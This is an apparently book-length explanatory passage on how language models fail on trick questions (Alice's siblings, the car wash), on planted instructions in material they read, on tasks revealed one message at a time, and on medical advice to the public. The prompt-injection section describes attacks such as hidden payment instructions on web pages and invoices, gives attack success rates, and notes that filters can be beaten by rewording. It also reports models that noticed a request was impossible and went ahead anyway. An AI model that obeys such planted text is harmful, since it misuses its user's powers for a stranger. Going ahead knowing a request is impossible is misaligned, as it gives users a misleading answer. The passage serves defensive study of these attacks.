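Alice has four sisters and one brother. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? He has five, because Alice is his sister too, but it is easy to repeat the "four" in the question. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues asked this question with four different pairs of numbers in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). GPT-4 almost always failed the version above and almost always solved the one with four brothers and one sister.

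*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), by the same team, gives fuller results. GPT-4o was right 58.9% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50.7%, averaged over the four versions, while many other models never answered correctly. Wrong answers were often the most common, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

Ambiguity about whether Alice has half-siblings can't explain why GPT-4 swung from near 0% to near 100% as the numbers changed, because half-siblings are equally possible whatever the numbers are. The models also had the basic skills. Those that did very poorly on the original question did well when asked how many girls were in the same family or how many siblings Alice had.

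Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the question became public, and solved it nearly every time. The model did badly on a close variant with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published. They suspected that the original had leaked into the model's training data. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original question, it showed the same pattern. This makes leakage plausible, though a month is not long for a question to get into the training data of a finished model.

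Reasoning models do better. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer problems, including one about male and female friends with an extra statement to remove any ambiguity. DeepSeek R1 solved 58.8% of the friends questions, compared with 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of much harder maths problems. Its success on the friends questions still depended heavily on the numbers used. On average across three of the newer problems, the largest conventional models scored below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and varied only slightly with the numbers. The researchers could not rule out leakage for these two either. By early 2025, then, the best reasoning models largely avoided the failure that made the question famous.

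### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media in which someone wants to wash their car, the nearest car wash is 50 metres from home, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Five models chose "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, the older and smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and Grok-4. GPT-5 chose it seven times, and 33 models never did. The usual reason given for not driving was that such a short drive wastes fuel.

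Some of the correct answers rested on poor reasoning. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still chose walking.

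### How a frequent pattern wins

In the first and longest stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Each adjustment to its parameters makes the token that actually came next more likely. People who write about going somewhere 50 metres away mostly walk, so a short distance makes "walk" a more likely answer. The purpose of the trip should override this, but people rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. If the model has learned a strong link between short distances and walking and only a weak one between washing and driving, it answers "walk". Models may fail the kiwi question for a similar reason, since "but five of them" often precedes a subtraction.

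Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested part of this explanation by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For seven open models they calculated

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk}\mid d)-\log p(\text{drive}\mid d),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking a distance $d$. They compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood that the car must be there would favour driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape:

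$$s_{\text{wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta.$$

The need for the car only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount, $\delta$. In six of the models, this shift was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance, and they switched to driving only when the car wash was farther away, at distances ranging from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving throughout, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. At 10 metres its coffee score was 0.9 and the average shift was −2.5. The sum is −1.6, which makes driving about five times as likely as walking. The strength of its preference still varied with distance. It also chose driving in only one of ten runs of Wunderlich's test, where the distance was different and it had to give its reasoning, so it did not understand the problem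 reliably.

The curves show that distance influences the answer, but they don't show that word frequency in the training data is the reason. *Embers of Autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), has more direct evidence. GPT-4 was better at counting the letters in lists of 30 than in lists of 29. Thirty letters are no easier to count, but "30" is more common in text. The losses that Kostić and colleagues measured with synonyms may also reflect a reliance on familiar words, although some of their synonyms spoiled technical terms.

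Since then, developers have also begun rewarding models for correct answers to problems that a program can check, which can favor a correct answer over the most common continuation. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but still did best when the task or answer was common. A model with a programming tool can also count the letters by running code.

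Models can also fail when they appear to have the relevant knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that rest on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that made them look like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. More numbers made failure more likely. Some models noticed the problem and went ahead anyway, and when later asked about the impossibility on its own, the models could often explain it.

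### Testing both versions

A model could also pass the car wash test by recommending driving for every errand. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for a vehicle, because a person can carry a lamp. Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the more demanding option when it is necessary, and $p_R$ how often it chooses it when it isn't. The difference is the model's selectivity:

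$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

A model that always recommends the car scores zero. Ten models, in the versions available in July 2026, answered every question seven times. The table shows results for four of them, with selectivity calculated before rounding.

| | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
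| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but in 18% of its answers to the edited questions, it acted on a requirement that the edit had removed. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of five raters agreed.

Pairs also help in judging remedies. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the car wash question from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reported 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instructions, but between 0% and 30% when they were part of a long prompt like those companies use in their products. Wu and colleagues also found that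 short prompts helped a great deal, but every one of their requests contained a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat every request as a trap would also have scored well. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for its goal, it caught hardly any more real requirements and wrongly applied unnecessary ones about 5 points more often.

### Objections and newer models

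Many people thought the car wash question was unfair. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". Only 71.5% of the 10,000 people who answered it for Wunderlich's test chose driving, about the same as GPT-5, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks something all people have. But the paired questions had passed a check for clarity, and models still chose the necessary option only 73% of the time when, as with the car wash, an object had to be at the destination. For other kinds of requirement, they chose it at least 92% of the time.

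The complaint that critics pick out embarrassing examples is fair for some of this research. Wu and colleagues rewrote their requests until a strong model failed and kept the ones that worked best, and they acknowledge that their results don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. On a broader set of 142 questions with hidden requirements, also from Li and colleagues, fourteen models averaged 84.2% overall but only 61.5% on questions where an object had to be present. The viral question therefore made the general problem look worse than it is, but it did expose a real weakness.

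Famous failures also tend to disappear. A researcher at IBM said that the car wash question no longer worked because models had learned it from Reddit, but some chatbots still failed when Horrocks (2026) tried a version of it in May for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. DeepSeek R1, which had failed in April, now passed, but Mistral's new default model failed in modes where its predecessor had succeeded. These were single runs, so chance may explain a few of the changes. Claude Opus 4.8 also chose driving in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, but it answered only once.

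A model that has learned the viral question may still fail a similar one. In July, Li and colleagues asked the ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models recommended driving 46% of the time.

Several leading models therefore no longer fail the original car wash question, at least when they reason first, and changing only the names and numbers in a school maths problem already caused GPT-4o only minor difficulty in 2024. There appear to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on GSM-NoOp, CatAttack, the newer Alice problems or the paired questions, so it is unclear whether they would still subtract the small kiwis or recommend walking to the tyre shop.

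## Instructions hidden in the material a model reads

The remark about sleeping cats was irrelevant to the maths problem, but it contained no instructions. A stranger can also add text that does, like the pale grey line on the forged invoice telling any AI system to pay a different account. Such text is a special case of messy input because, unlike random typing errors, it is designed to cause a particular failure, and an attacker can try new wording whenever an attempt doesn't work.

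Attackers have begun to plant hidden instructions on real websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### One stream of tokens

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a village bakery's web page. The page lists opening hours and prices, and near the bottom it has an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to add a rhyme about bread. The harness fetches the page and puts its text into the prompt, along with the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A good summary would leave out the rhyme or mention the instruction. But training has made the model likely to write a rhyme after text that contains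 a request for one, as the bakery's page does.

Developers can mark where the page begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. A model can learn to give less weight to requests between them, but nothing forces it to. It also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because users want some of them followed, as when a user asks an agent to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. Even Marlow Print's genuine invoice includes instructions for where the publisher should send the money. Whether the agent should comply depends on who wrote the instruction and what the user wanted.

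Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers found a reliable remedy. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed in the "name" box, the visitor can type something that the database carries out as a further command. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

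A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database handles the two differently, while a model only ever predicts the next token. Current defences try to add the distinction to the model. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may always be able to trick it into misusing the powers its user gave it.

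In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security researcher Bruce Schneier compared language models with the American telephone network of the 1960s. Callers could make free calls by whistling the right note into a pay phone, because the network's control signals travelled on the same line as voices. AT&T changed the tones or tried to keep them secret, but only moving the control signals to a separate channel ended the trick permanently. Schneier argued that engineers can't yet do the same for a language model, because it is useful only if the text it reads can change what it does. He expected somebody to find a way eventually.

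By July 2026, Schneier was calling prevention "impossible in the general case" in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. A reader objected that the paper behind this claim dealt with users who talk a model out of its rules, not with planted text, and that a different design might keep instructions separate from the material a model reads. The objection is reasonable, because although nobody can guarantee that today's models will resist an attack while they take in both as one stream, this doesn't prove that no language model ever could. OpenAI has said that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes security guidance for programmers, still called it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,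 OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### How often attacks succeed

The best current models resist nearly all known attacks. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark with AI developers, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions, where participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money, and Gray Swan chose those that worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that a single attempt against the model succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

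These percentages depend heavily on which attacks are in the test. In July, on an earlier version of the benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The September version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 rose to 4.8%. The July test also covered three versions of GPT-5.6, and the rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

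A fixed list of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. It also ran a browser test with attacks from earlier work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The safeguards are filters that inspect incoming material, plus a check on the agent's actions in the browser test.

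| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Programming, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

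The model did much worse on the programming test than against single attacks, 99.9% of which it had resisted. The 56.87% is more useful as evidence that a determined attacker can find a weakness than as an estimate of the risk to an ordinary user. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test, whereas a real attacker seldom knows exactly how the target works. Making 200 attempts would also give the victim plenty of chances to notice the attack.

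Most of the successful attacks in the programming tests were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic runs a separate filter that looks for people misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking and passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among those, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, since the filter could have diverted the most dangerous requests. The distinction matters little to users, because the product includes both models.

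More capable models aren't always more resistant to hidden instructions. In the programming test, with reasoning on and safeguards off, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 but only 19.47% against Claude Sonnet 5. Switching reasoning off raised the rate for Sonnet 5 to 40.30% but lowered it for Opus 5 to 84.94%. When the models operated a computer through its screen, reasoning made both more resistant.

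Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In November, the company also announced an upgrade to Fable in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A low rate for one attempt can become a high one over many. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

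$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

In late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall suggests that vulnerability is concentrated in certain tasks, where an attacker soon succeeds, and that the model resists even a hundred attempts on others.

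An attack's success depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A firm that looked only at the programming result could badly underestimate the risk of letting an agent operate its accounting software on screen.

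An attacker can also make many attempts while targeting each victim only once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If identical agents read them all, an email that works on one will probably work on many of the others.

### Defences

Developers train models to rank the sources of instructions, so that the operator's rules and the user's request count for more than a sentence on a web page. In the bakery example, a well-trained model would recognise that the user asked for a summary and that the request for a rhyme came from the page. This training needs more attacks than people can write. OpenAI therefore built an automated attacker, which it describes in *GPT-Red* (2026), so that it could find and fix weaknesses before releasing a model. It also wanted a stronger attacker because its latest models did so well on the usual tests that the scores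 were no longer very informative.

Filters inspect material before the model acts on it. They cut the success rate of the stronger Shade from 56.87% to 12.80%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the message. If the filter is itself a language model, it may be open to the same kind of attack.

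A more dependable approach is to limit what the agent can do after a successful attack. David C favours fixed rules in ordinary software, which an attacker can't override with clever wording. He also repeats a suggestion that when a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the text's author. The bakery has no right to read the user's email, so an assistant shouldn't have access to that email while reading the bakery's page. The publisher's agent could prepare a payment from an invoice, but the payment system would not send money to a new account without a person's approval.

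Some designs separate the part that reads from the part that acts. One model receives only the user's request and plans the work. Another reads the untrusted page but has no tools, and ordinary software passes on only the facts the plan needs, such as an amount and a date. A request hidden in the page then can't add a step to the plan. The drawback is that the agent can't freely change its plan in response to something useful on the page. The design also doesn't protect against false facts. If the forged invoice gives a fraudster's account number in the proper box, the reading model will copy it correctly and the acting model will send the payment to that account.

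These defences work best together. In Anthropic's September browser test, filters on incoming text and a check on outgoing actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. In July, the company had reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which led The Decoder to ask whether the problem was solved. But in the September test, which used a different set of 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the safeguards were off. The protection therefore comes partly from the software around the model, and nobody has shown that it would hold against attacks designed to defeat both layers.

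### Context and the comparison with people

Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that people resist such tricks because they judge context. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay on the blog Schneier on Security, they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows who is speaking, what customers normally ask for and what the job allows. If something feels wrong, the worker can stop and ask the manager. They argue that a language model reduces all this context to similarities between pieces of text and tends to go ahead when it should ask.

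The essay says models regularly fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader, but in newer results Fable 5.1 resisted 999 in 1,000 attacks that had worked well on other models. It must be picking up some sign that the planted request is out of place. The stronger Shade, however, defeated Opus 5 in nine out of ten attempts, so a persistent attacker can get round whatever signs that model relies on. Schneier and Raghavan are also inconsistent in calling the problem unsolvable, since they later write that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

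The obvious reply is that people fall for phishing messages that appear to come from a bank or a colleague. The essay concedes that people are often fooled, and describes a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The drive-through example also makes people look hard to fool because the demand is so crude, whereas a forged invoice with a plausible story about a new bank account would fool many bookkeepers.

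When a reader of Schneier's 2024 essay asked whether anyone could trust a human assistant either, Schneier replied that it matters how often each makes mistakes and whether they make the same kinds. Directly comparing an office's phishing rate with a Gray Swan score can't settle this, because phishing emails are written to fool people, while Gray Swan's attacks are written to fool models. A person might also never see text that a web page hides from view. A fair comparison would give bookkeepers and agents the same invoices, powers and number of attempts, with some attacks designed for each. The bookkeepers would have to believe they were doing ordinary work. If the agent had its filters, they would also need their usual protections, such as a colleague who approves new accounts.

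Such a test would probably find some weaknesses that models share with people and some that they don't. A competent person might also pay a convincing forgery, so an agent that does so isn't showing brittleness. But an agent that adds a rhyme about bread to a summary because of an instruction on the bakery's page has failed at something a person would find easy.

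## Missing information and conversations with real people

Attackers mislead a model by adding something to its input, but ordinary users more often leave something out, because they forget what the model can't know or haven't yet worked out what they want. A request is underspecified if it omits something needed to carry it out correctly. Most of the real requests to coding agents that Kim and colleagues collected were underspecified.

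To deal with such a request, a model must notice the gap, decide whether to ask about it, and revise its work when the answer comes. Asking isn't always right, since questions take up the user's time. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a wrong guess costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$pL>c.$$

Suppose the publisher's folder held only the first Marlow Print invoice and a note about damaged books, and the agent put the chance of an agreed reduction at 10%. Paying the full amount by mistake would cost the publisher £225.40, so the expected loss from guessing is £22.54, which easily justifies asking a one-line question. If the agent is only unsure whether to write "March" or "Mar" in the payment reference, it should pick one and carry on.

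Even people who write tests have difficulty noticing when information is missing. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people checked 504 conversations in which a task's details arrived one message at a time, with labels showing when the model had enough information to answer. They found some labels that marked a detail as essential when it only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. The researchers had to correct the labels and drop 81 conversations.

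Training models to reason better can also make them worse at this step. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that such training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer. Models rewarded for correct answers may get little practice at recognising when a question has no correct answer.

### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

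In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when the missing details arrive late. They split 600 complete tasks, including programming, database queries and school maths, into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the opponent, the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a gain of only 12. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and must then abandon that answer.

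A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. Each conversation ended when the assistant gave the right answer or the pieces ran out, so the assistant could make several attempts. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models and ran each version of a task ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

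Every model did worse on every kind of task, and scores fell by 39% on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, dropped from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries and from 90.2% to 64.3% on maths. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models that received the same pieces as a list in a single message kept 95.1% of their original performance. The number of messages did not matter by itself either. GPT-4o translated a ten-sentence document at least as well when the sentences arrived two at a time, probably because new sentences seldom required it to change its earlier translations.

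Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into aptitude, which is roughly how well a model does on its best runs, and unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs. Let $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ be the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same task. Then

$$A=P_{90},\qquad U=P_{90}-P_{10}.$$

When the tasks were split, the models could often still solve them, but not reliably. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same split task were about 50 points apart.

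These definitions make the loss of aptitude look small, though. Four of the six kinds of task are scored either 0 or 100. With the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that solves such a task in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. A drop from ten successes to two therefore counts entirely as unreliability. A user who has only one conversation would hardly notice whether the model had lost aptitude or reliability.

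The conversations suggest that the models went wrong by proposing complete answers too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then building on those answers instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which a model may later treat as something the user said.

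A model's earlier mistakes in a conversation lower its accuracy even when it has every fact. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when a single message listed all the pieces, but 76.6% when the same list came at the end of a conversation that had split them across several messages. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise people to start a new conversation with everything in one message, rather than argue with a model that has gone wrong.

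Splitting the tasks into just two pieces was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable, so the problem isn't limited to requests split into five tiny messages, which few people would send. The test was too easy in one respect, because the simulated user always revealed every necessary fact in the end, and real users may not.

### Models from 2026

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on four of the six kinds of task, with the pieces in a more logical order. GPT-5.2's average fell from 91.1% to 48.5%. (The paper gives the first figure as 92.7%, but its scores for the four tasks average 91.1%.) DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

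GPT-5.5 did much better on maths when the user only added facts than when the user also changed the request. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) used a simulated user who could also change a detail, for example by asking for a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York, or switch to a related task, such as booking a table. Each type of change occurred twice in a conversation. The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates in per cent.

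| What the user did | School maths | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the complete request at once | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Added facts twice | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Changed details twice | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switched tasks twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Did all of these | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The maths result doesn't mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem Laban and Hayashi found, because only two additions came late, and phrases like "Wait, I forgot to mention" drew attention to them. The search score fell by 19 points when the user added facts but by only 8 when the user made all the changes. With 100 search tasks and 50 repair tasks, some of the differences are probably due to chance.

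Switching tasks did the most consistent harm in maths and database queries. The model has to discard part of the earlier conversation and keep the rest, and it may confuse the two. After each message, Tack and colleagues asked the older GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time with two added facts, but 82% with two task switches.

Models that look up documents before answering have a further problem because a vague message also makes a poor search query. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that required facts from several documents. When the user gave the clues one at a time, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. Some systems retrieved the wrong documents, while others found the right ones but failed to combine them.

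In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. This drop is harder to interpret because the judging model had no access to evidence from earlier tasks in the conversation. Some correct answers may therefore have looked unsupported.

### Guessing and asking

Liu and colleagues argue that guessing is a sensible response to how developers train models. Training rewards helpful replies and often penalises evasive ones, so a model given a vague request infers what a typical user would want and answers that, though the actual user may want something else. The researchers conclude that larger models and better training can't solve this problem on their own, because the missing information isn't in the conversation.

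Their remedy is a second language model that rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request before the first model answers. The second model follows a short list of rules drawn from earlier failures, such as using only what the user said and ignoring the assistant's speculation. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%.

The success of the remedy counts against part of the explanation. The rewriting model had the same conversation and some general rules, so the conversation must have contained the necessary facts. GPT-5.2 lacked a good way of separating them from its own guesses. Training can apparently teach this. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small models to hold off answering while details were missing and, at the end, to answer as they would have answered the complete request. The improvement was consistent across five models, and the study calls this type of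 failure "largely closeable".

If a user never mentions an important fact, the model has to ask for it, because rewriting the conversation or combining its pieces more carefully can't recover information that isn't there.

### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated user with real people. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about symptoms such as a persistent headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so that participants had to pick out what mattered.

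In late 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant dealt with up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

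Much of the information never got from the person to the model. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone from the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some relevant information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

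More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about half as many participants included one in their final answer. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

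Some of the advice was also bad. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, it gave a user in Britain part of an American telephone number and the Australian emergency number.

These models are now old, and the participants weren't ill. A person in real pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a written scenario, or might panic and describe it less well. Newer models are more knowledgeable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on the kind of questions that patients with breathing problems ask, and GPT-5.5 gave the best answers. But all three treated some urgent cases as less urgent than they were, and no patients took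 part, so the study didn't test whether patients would understand the advice.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. But follow-up questions may simply be harder, since patients tend to ask about whatever the first answer left unclear.

### The way patients write

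In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) at MIT changed the wording of patients' messages without altering the medical facts, for example by adding typos, extra spaces, slang and uncertain or dramatic language. The four models they tested then recommended treating the problem at home about 7 to 9% more often. Uncertain wording could be a legitimate clue that a symptom is mild, so a shift in advice isn't always a mistake. But the team reported that in later work the same changes did not make clinicians less accurate, which suggests that the shift reflected brittleness and not just harder questions.

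Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, draws a more alarming conclusion from weaker evidence, warning that minor rewording can alter clinical advice and produce harmful output. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and some specialised medical models on 100 exam questions. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when synonyms replaced some of the words, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. A response counted as valid could still contain the wrong diagnosis, so the figures don't show how often rewording changed a diagnosis. The study also wrongly used "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body.

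### Simulated patients

A system built to ask questions can do very well. Microsoft's MAI-DxO questions the patient and orders tests before it makes a diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that compared it with generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

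The physicians and the AI system in Microsoft's study had to find out the facts in the same way, so the result is strong evidence that AI can choose good questions and interpret the answers. But a simulated patient who is asked whether the pain spreads to the left arm gives a clear answer that is consistent with the rest of the case. A real patient may have forgotten, may not know what counts as spreading, or may play down the pain for fear of going to hospital. Much of a doctor's skill lies in dealing with such answers, and the physicians in the study had little opportunity to use it. The system also gave its diagnosis to an examiner, whereas in the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues the advice went to members of the public, who had to decide whether to believe it.

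Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the participant, instructed to use simple language and not to invent symptoms. These simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. They also behaved much more alike. In most combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. They named the right conditions in different scenarios than people did, so a high score with simulated patients is a poor guide to which cases will go wrong with real ones.

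### People without lawyers

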